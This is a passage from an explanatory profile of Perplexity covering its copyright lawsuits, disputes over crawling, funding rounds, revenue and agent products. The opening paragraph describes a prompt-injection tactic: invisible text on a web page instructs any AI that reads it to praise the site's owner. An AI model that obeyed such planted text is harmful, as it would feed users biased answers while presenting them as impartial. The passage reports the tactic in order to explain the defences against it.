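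Sellers can still try to influence an answer engine that doesn't accept paid advertising. The network of "best software" pages described earlier, for example, did not need to buy an ad from Perplexity. Srinivas told Fridman that a website can include invisible text instructing any AI that reads it to praise the owner. He called the defense a game of cat and mouse, in which the company can't foresee every trick and has to react to some of them.

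### Who owns a fact

At Stanford, the host asked Srinivas about a lawsuit by News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, and a letter from *The New York Times* demanding that Perplexity stop using its content. He answered that nobody has a copyright on truth or facts. He gave the example of the host's own remark that the *Times* had sued Perplexity. Someone else had reported that fact, he said, but nobody could forbid her to repeat it.

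The host had not said that, and the *Times* did not sue until a year later. The slip doesn't affect his legal point, but it shows how a fact can change when someone passes it on. The *Times* now makes a similar complaint, that Perplexity displays invented material beside the newspaper's trademarks.

What Srinivas says about the law is correct but incomplete. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed in February against the *Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, opens with a 1991 Supreme Court decision that authors cannot copyright facts. Srinivas acknowledged that they can copyright their wording, but he argued that this mattered mainly for companies that train models on articles, and that Perplexity only consults articles as sources.

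That distinction does not answer the *Times*'s complaint, which is largely about Perplexity consulting the newspaper's articles. The *Times* alleges that Perplexity copies articles into its index and feeds them to a model, and that some answers are identical or very similar to them. Even if an answer takes only facts from an article, Perplexity may have needed permission to copy the whole article.

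Srinivas responded to the charge of plagiarism by saying that Perplexity always tries to credit its sources. This is a reasonable defense against plagiarism, but copying an article is still copying when the author is named. The credits may even help the news outlets suing Perplexity. In Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*, the attorney James Rubinowitz says that Perplexity probably "shot itself in the foot" by making its sources so easy to trace.

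### The missing visits

Publishers earn money from visitors through ads and subscriptions, so an answer that saves the reader a click can cost them income even if it is legal. Srinivas told Kahn that Perplexity had been open with publishers that it would send them fewer visitors.

The Pew Research Center tracked how 900 American adults used Google in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. The summary may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows summaries more often for questions that a short text can answer.

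Kahn also cites figures from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, on how many pages a company's software copies for each visitor it sends back. For Google, the ratio rose from 2 in 2015 to 18 in 2025. It was 1,500 for OpenAI and 60,000 for Anthropic. These companies also collect pages to train their models, so the ratios exaggerate the effect of answers alone. Kahn gives no ratio for Perplexity.

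Srinivas's remedy was a program, announced in July 2024, under which Perplexity gave publishers part of the ad revenue from answers that used their work. He compared this to Spotify's payments to musicians. He preferred it to paying a fixed fee for a few years, because by the end of that time an AI company might have absorbed the material and lost interest. He pointed out that Google had never shared the ad revenue from its results pages. *Time*, *Der Spiegel* and *Fortune*, the magazine Kahn writes for, were among the first to join.

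The publishers' share depended on the sponsored questions. To protect the answers, Srinivas had chosen a less profitable kind of ad, which left less to share. When Perplexity gave up ads, that source of money disappeared.

A second program did not depend on ads. In August 2025, Perplexity launched Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription with 80% of the fee set aside for publishers, according to a news report quoted by Tsai (2025) in *The New York Times Sues Perplexity*. The publishers' share is $48 a year per subscriber. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, reports that News Corp can earn up to $50 million a year from a single deal with Meta. Perplexity would need more than a million Comet Plus subscribers to pay that much to all its publishers together.

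Revenue sharing can work in principle, but only if the payments make up for the lost visits, and Srinivas has offered no calculation showing that they would. At Stanford he expected the conflict to be over in "a year or two", but two years later there were more lawsuits.

### Taking pages without permission

A publisher who dislikes the terms should at least be able to refuse them. Srinivas has said that Perplexity's crawler must respect a site's robots.txt file, which would let publishers refuse. But in June 2024 the magazine *Wired* and the developer Robb Knight separately reported that Perplexity was using undisclosed IP addresses to read pages that sites had put off limits in these files. Srinivas denied that Perplexity ignored robots.txt, but suggested that outside crawlers it relied on did. He would not promise to stop using them on *Wired*'s site.

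In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get past sites' blocks. Perplexity denied it and called Cloudflare's report a publicity stunt. Cloudflare has a commercial interest, since it offers publishers tools to block crawlers or charge them, but its accusation resembles what *Wired* and Knight had found a year earlier.

The use of outside suppliers is now central to a lawsuit by the discussion site Reddit. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses three scraping companies of disguising their software as human users to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results. It alleges that they accessed almost three billion results pages in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also says it used traceable content, the digital equivalent of marked banknotes, to catch Perplexity.

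Perplexity replied that the law Reddit invoked does not prohibit buying scraped data, and that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). That law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids getting around technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that the judge let Reddit's claims under the act go ahead on July 31, 2026. The judge found it plausible that Perplexity had conspired with the scrapers, according to Tobitt, but has not yet decided whether it did.

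The kind of barrier matters under this law. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes a case in which a judge held that ignoring robots.txt does not break it. The file is like a keep-out sign, while Reddit's case concerns SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated access to its results, which is more like a lock. Ignoring robots.txt may therefore be legal under this law, even though Srinivas presented obeying it as a duty.

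### The copyright cases

The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, the News Corp company that publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, filed the oldest of the main suits on October 21, 2024, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2024). The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2025. Law360 also reports that in April 2026 she ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user logs. The deadline for expert evidence was October 19, 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026 in Dow Jones* (2026).

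Encyclopædia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity on September 10, 2025, and in September 2026 the court ordered the company to produce more data on its retrieval system. The *Times* and the *Tribune* sued in December 2025, and CNN sued in May 2026 over more than 17,000 stories, videos and other works. No court appears to have decided yet whether Perplexity's answers infringe copyright.

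In several of these cases, Perplexity argues that if an answer does copy an article, the user made the copy. Its February memorandum relies on a 2008 appeals court decision about the cable company Cablevision. The court held that a customer who picks a program to record makes the copy, even though the company built and runs the machine. Perplexity reasons that someone who asks for a detailed summary of a particular article also makes the copy. It filed a new version of the motion in April 2026, after the newspapers amended their complaints. The newspapers replied in May that Perplexity could not blame users for what its own system produces, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

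The comparison works best when a user names an article. Someone who asks why refuse collectors are on strike has not picked a text to copy, so Perplexity chooses the pages and paragraphs. Srinivas's main argument for an answer engine is that it spares people this work.

The motion leaves for later the question of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copy harms the market for the original, so the old slogan "Skip the links" matters. It promised to save users time, but the *Times* quotes it as evidence that Perplexity is a substitute for its journalism. In the February memorandum, Perplexity stresses that users are free to click through to the sources.

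Some of the publishers suing Perplexity are willing to work with AI companies on other terms. Tobitt reports that CNN had signed an AI deal with Google by November 2026.

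## How Srinivas describes growth and funding

The lawsuits have not put investors off. Perplexity was valued at about $9 billion in late 2024, shortly after the first big copyright suit, and within a year its valuation had reached $20 billion. Srinivas's fundraising stories are mostly about an earlier period, when the company had little to offer except a demonstration.

### A link instead of slides

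In the talk that McDowell published, Srinivas said he was bad at making decks, the slides founders usually use to pitch investors. The deck for Perplexity's Series A, its first large funding round, was minimal. He made none for the next round, and after that he wrote memos.

In the early days Srinivas showed people the Twitter search instead. Yarats had been at New York University and knew Yann LeCun, a professor there who was also Meta's chief AI scientist. When the founders heard that LeCun was back from a long vacation in France, they waited outside his office for hours, through his lunch, and got 30 minutes with him. They let him search his own tweets and see who replied to him. According to Srinivas, LeCun decided to invest after about ten minutes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked for a deck and got a link to the product. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, tried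 it and invested, even though Perplexity hoped to replace Google's links.

When LeCun searched for himself, he could see at once that the results were right because he knew the subject. That made it a good demonstration, and searching for oneself later spread on Twitter for the same reason. He learned less about how the tool would do on a subject he didn't know. Srinivas concludes that a working link is better than a pitch deck, but it also helped that Yarats already knew LeCun.

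According to Srinivas, Perplexity's Series A nearly fell through. In early 2023 he and Yarats shook hands on terms at the office of NEA, a venture capital firm. Then The Verge reported that Microsoft was about to release a version of Bing with AI answers. Investors usually take about 30 days to examine a company before they pay, and can withdraw during that time. After the news, another firm that had made an offer extended this period to 45 days, which Srinivas took as a bad sign. When NEA asked for a call on Saturday, he expected it to back out. Instead, NEA told him it had seen the news but would still invest. The account is his alone, but it fits the dates, since Perplexity announced the round in March.

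### Building on other companies' models

The Stanford host asked what protected a company that owned neither the content nor the models it used. Srinivas said she was politely calling Perplexity a "wrapper", a product that puts an interface and some software around someone else's model.

He answered that training models was a different business. "You either raise $10 billion or you don't do this thing at all," he said, and he pointed to start-ups that had tried and no longer existed. Kahn gives a humbler explanation. In 2022 the founders were broke, training an LLM could cost tens of millions of dollars, and five or six companies were already doing it. At the start, Perplexity could afford neither the tens of millions to train one model nor the $10 billion that Srinivas seems to have thought it cost to keep competing.

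He also expected models to become cheap and interchangeable. If several companies sell models of similar quality, none of them can charge much, and a customer can switch when a better one appears. Prices did fall quickly, and Perplexity now uses models from many companies. But its suppliers also became its competitors. *3个90后创业4年，公司估值2000亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), points out that Perplexity's best answers depend on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, any of which could raise prices or restrict access.

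At Stanford, Srinivas replied that most successful businesses are wrappers of some kind. Coca-Cola, he said, would not have worked without refrigeration. But Perplexity's position is more awkward because OpenAI and Google sell rival answer engines, whereas refrigerator makers did not sell a rival cola.

Srinivas is more convincing about the work outside the model, which he stressed on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Perplexity's own search index, for example, makes it less dependent on other search companies. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Gunning for Google with Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas*, he says OpenAI and Anthropic are building indexes too, so an index may be necessary but not much of an advantage.

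Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, reports that Srinivas wasn't worried about losing access to suppliers' models. Srinivas said that Anthropic and Google had congratulated him on his latest product, and that Perplexity would adapt if a supplier changed its terms. That is a good answer if one supplier cuts Perplexity off, but not if all of them favor their own products. In January 2026, Perplexity signed a three-year, $750 million agreement with Microsoft that covers cloud computing and access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The contract probably makes a sudden cutoff less likely.

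### Rounds and valuations

A company's valuation is the price investors pay for a small part of it, scaled up to the whole. An investor who pays $100 million at a valuation of $18 billion gets a little over half a percent of the shares, and the other owners may not be able to sell theirs at that price.

Asianet Newsable, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Perplexity wanted an $18 billion valuation for a $500 million round in May 2025. Investors resisted, and the round closed at $14 billion. New investors then approached the company, which raised another $100 million from them at the $18 billion valuation.

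Huxiu has the most complete list of rounds. For the earlier valuations, Clark and Palazzolo's *IVP Leads Investment in AI Search Startup Perplexity at $500 Million Valuation* is closer to the events, and Muppidi's *Google Challenger Perplexity Promises Booming Growth, Rosy Margins* covers the company's pitch to investors in late 2024. Particle.news' *Perplexity Raises $200 Million at $20 Billion Valuation* summarizes reports on the September 2025 round, and Michael West Media's *Nvidia discusses Perplexity investment* (2026) relays The Information's report on the latest talks. In the table, "announced" means a source refers to an announcement by Perplexity, and "reported" means the figure comes from the press.

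| Date | Amount | Valuation | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | $3.1 million (seed) | Not given | Reported | Huxiu |
| March 2023 | $25.6 million (Series A) | $150 million | Round announced, valuation reported | Huxiu; Clark and Palazzolo |
| January 2024 | $73.6 million | $520 million | Reported | Huxiu |
| April 2024 | About $63 million | Over $1 billion | Announced | Huxiu |
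| Mid-2024 | $250 million | $3 billion | Reported | Huxiu |
| Late 2024 | $500 million | $9 billion | Reported | Muppidi |
| May 2025 | $500 million | $14 billion | Reported | Asianet Newsable |
| July 2025 | $100 million | $18 billion | Reported | Asianet Newsable |
| September 2025 | $200 million | $20 billion | Reported | Particle.news |
| Early 2026 | Not given | About $21.2 billion | Reported, doubtful | Huxiu |
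| August 2026 | Under discussion | Over $30 billion | Talks reported | Michael West Media |

The amounts add up to about $1.7 billion. Particle.news cites a total of roughly $1.5 billion from PitchBook, an investment tracker, so some of the reported amounts may be too high or overlap. Reuters could not immediately verify the round at a $20 billion valuation, according to Arab News' *Perplexity finalizes $20 billion valuation round, the Information reports*. The early 2026 round is the least certain, because Huxiu names no investors for it and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly eyes another investment in Perplexity AI at a $30B valuation* (2026) says Perplexity last raised money about a year before August 2026, at a $20 billion valuation.

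The talks with Nvidia had not led to a confirmed deal by early December 2026, but they may still have succeeded, since a private company can close a round without announcing it. In October, Pritchard (2026), in *Perplexity Valuation 2026*, traced most of the valuations in circulation to one round in 2025.

Nvidia, already a shareholder, had first considered licensing Perplexity's technology and hiring some of its staff, according to Free Press Journal. Nvidia also sells the chips that AI services run on. Ehsan (2026), in *Perplexity Wants a $30 Billion Valuation Before Its 2028 IPO*, describes the objection that Nvidia would be funding a buyer of its own chips, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, saw nothing circular in this. The objection matters for the valuation because an investor that expects chip sales in return may accept a higher price than one that can profit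 only from the shares.

### Revenue and users

Srinivas announced in November 2026 that Perplexity's annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion, according to *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), a one-line item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). Annualized revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year, so a company that takes in $83 million in a month can report about $1 billion. Perplexity's actual revenue for 2026 will be well below $1 billion, because it began the year at a pace of less than $250 million a year.

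Sacra's *Perplexity*, a profile by a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, helps to fill the gaps between the company's own figures.

| Date | Figure | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2 million visitors | Company | Perplexity |
| Late 2023 | $3 million annualized revenue | Press report | Clark and Palazzolo |
| End of 2024 | $63 million annualized revenue | Outside estimate | Sacra |
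| March 2025 | $100 million annualized revenue | Company | Kahn |
| May 2025 | 780 million queries in the month | Company | Kahn |
| September 2025 | Over $150 million annualized revenue | Company | Particle.news |
| End of 2025 | $232 million annualized revenue | Outside estimate | Sacra |
| March 2026 | $454 million annualized revenue | Outside estimate | Sacra |
| August 2026 | Over $750 million annualized revenue | Press report | Michael West Media |
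| August 2026 | Over 100 million monthly users | Company | Huxiu |
| November 2026 | $1 billion annualized revenue | Srinivas | Eastmoney |

The revenue figures are fairly consistent, and Perplexity has beaten its own forecasts. Its late 2024 pitch projected $127 million for 2025 and $656 million by the end of 2026, according to Muppidi. *Until 2028*, an article on the site it-daily, reports that Srinivas later told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* he was aiming for $1 billion by 2026. Perplexity reached that target about six weeks early.

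However, the figures for 2025 and 2026 may not measure quite the same thing. Several of the earlier figures are for recurring revenue, which normally means subscriptions the company expects customers to renew. In 2026 Perplexity added charges based on use. This income is harder to project over a year, because a customer who pays for a large job in November may not have one in December.

The usage figures are harder to compare, because visitors, queries and active users are different things. In May 2025, Google still had more than a hundred visits for every query Perplexity handled. For 2026, Huxiu cites other data that put monthly users at 30 to 45 million, less than half the company's figure. Partnerships may also make usage grow faster than revenue. Kahn describes one with Motorola that gave buyers of some phones three free months of Perplexity's paid version.

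Dividing valuation by annualized revenue gives a rough idea of how much growth investors were paying for:

- July 2025: $18 billion ÷ $100 million = 180
- August 2026: $30 billion ÷ $750 million = 40

The first ratio is too high, because the revenue figure dates from March and sales had grown by July. The dates match better for September 2025, when a $20 billion valuation and $150 million in revenue give a ratio of about 133. The second ratio uses a valuation that Nvidia and Perplexity were still discussing. Even so, the ratio clearly fell, because revenue rose 7.5 times between the two dates and the valuation only about 1.7 times. Perplexity's revenue had caught up with much of its earlier valuation.

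Huxiu calls 40 high compared with 34 for OpenAI and 20.5 for Anthropic. This comparison is unreliable because it values Anthropic at about $85 billion, while *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file* (Dina, 2026) gives $965 billion for June 2026.

### From answers to agents

In July 2025 Perplexity launched Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can read open tabs, send emails, fill in forms and book travel. Dmitry Shevelenko, the company's chief business officer, told Kahn that the browser is where people spend their day on a computer. Comet could also give Perplexity the kind of knowledge about users' habits that Google gets from Chrome and Gmail. Shevelenko thought Google might find it too expensive to offer such an assistant to Chrome's three billion users. A month later Perplexity offered to buy Chrome for $34.5 billion, far more than Perplexity was worth.

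Comet was at first available only on the most expensive plan, but Perplexity made it free in October 2025. It may have attracted subscribers since then, though reports attribute more of the growth in 2026 to another product, Perplexity Computer.

On February 25, 2026, Perplexity launched Computer, an agent that carries out a task in many steps instead of only answering a question. A user might ask it to research a market and write a report. It divides the work among different models and can keep going for hours or months. Goldman counted 19 models at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated the work and wrote code, Google's Gemini did in-depth research, and xAI's Grok handled quick, light tasks.

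Srinivas contrasted Computer, which works in a closed environment in the cloud, with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that typically runs on the user's own machine. He compared OpenClaw's approach to malware because such an agent can damage files or expose passwords. But soon afterward, in April, Perplexity introduced Personal Computer, an extension that runs on the user's own device.

Sacra credits Computer and the new usage-based charges for the jump to $454 million in March. The timing supports this, since Sacra's estimate for the end of 2025 was about half as high. The Information's sources were more careful and credited Computer with part of the growth.

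Shevelenko says in StationLM's *AI Agents* that Perplexity could not have built Computer before November or December 2025, because models could not yet work on long tasks. This supports Srinivas's decision to rely on other companies' models, since Perplexity could build a new product as those models improved, without paying to train its own. But OpenAI and Anthropic could use the same advances, and they sell agents that compete with Computer.

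Srinivas now says that Perplexity sells the coordination of many models. "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool," he told Goldman. 20VC's *Aravind Srinivas* (2026) lists "Why Search Is Not the Future of AI" among the topics of his June 2026 interview. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because in the Stanford talk he already wanted Perplexity to book flights and buy things. He recalled Bill Gates saying in 2018 that advanced AI would let everyone live like Gates, who had people to read for him and plan his travel.

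The growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that answers are better than links, since a company may pay for an agent to debug its code without having an opinion on search.

### Losses and a stock market listing

Kahn reported that Perplexity was unprofitable in July 2025 and was spending so fast that it frequently needed new funding. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence told him that the company was too small to compete and that its best outcome would be a sale to Apple. Revenue has since grown about tenfold, which addresses part of that criticism but doesn't show that the losses have ended. Perplexity has to pay for models and computing, and an agent that works for hours uses far more of both than a short answer does. The Microsoft agreement alone costs about as much per year as Perplexity's annualized revenue when it signed.

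In 2025 Srinivas denied that Perplexity was short of money and said it did not intend to hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, before 2028, according to The Business Times' *Perplexity planning 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, reports CNBC* (2026). He told CNBC on June 8, 2026, that he was still "planning for something in 2028", according to The Straits Times' *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports* (2026). OpenAI had filed for an IPO that day, and Anthropic had filed a week earlier. Waiting would let Perplexity see how investors received both larger companies. Shevelenko told Reuters that holding to 2028 as the "earliest date" had helped build a healthy business, Hiru News reports.

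Five months later, in November, Srinivas considered a listing possible as early as 2027, according to Dobler (2026), in *Srinivas*. Around the same time, he announced $1 billion in annualized revenue. The 2027 date is not a firm plan, but it drops the limit that Shevelenko had just praised. To list in the United States, Perplexity would have to publish audited accounts, which would show outsiders how much it earns in a full year and how much it loses.
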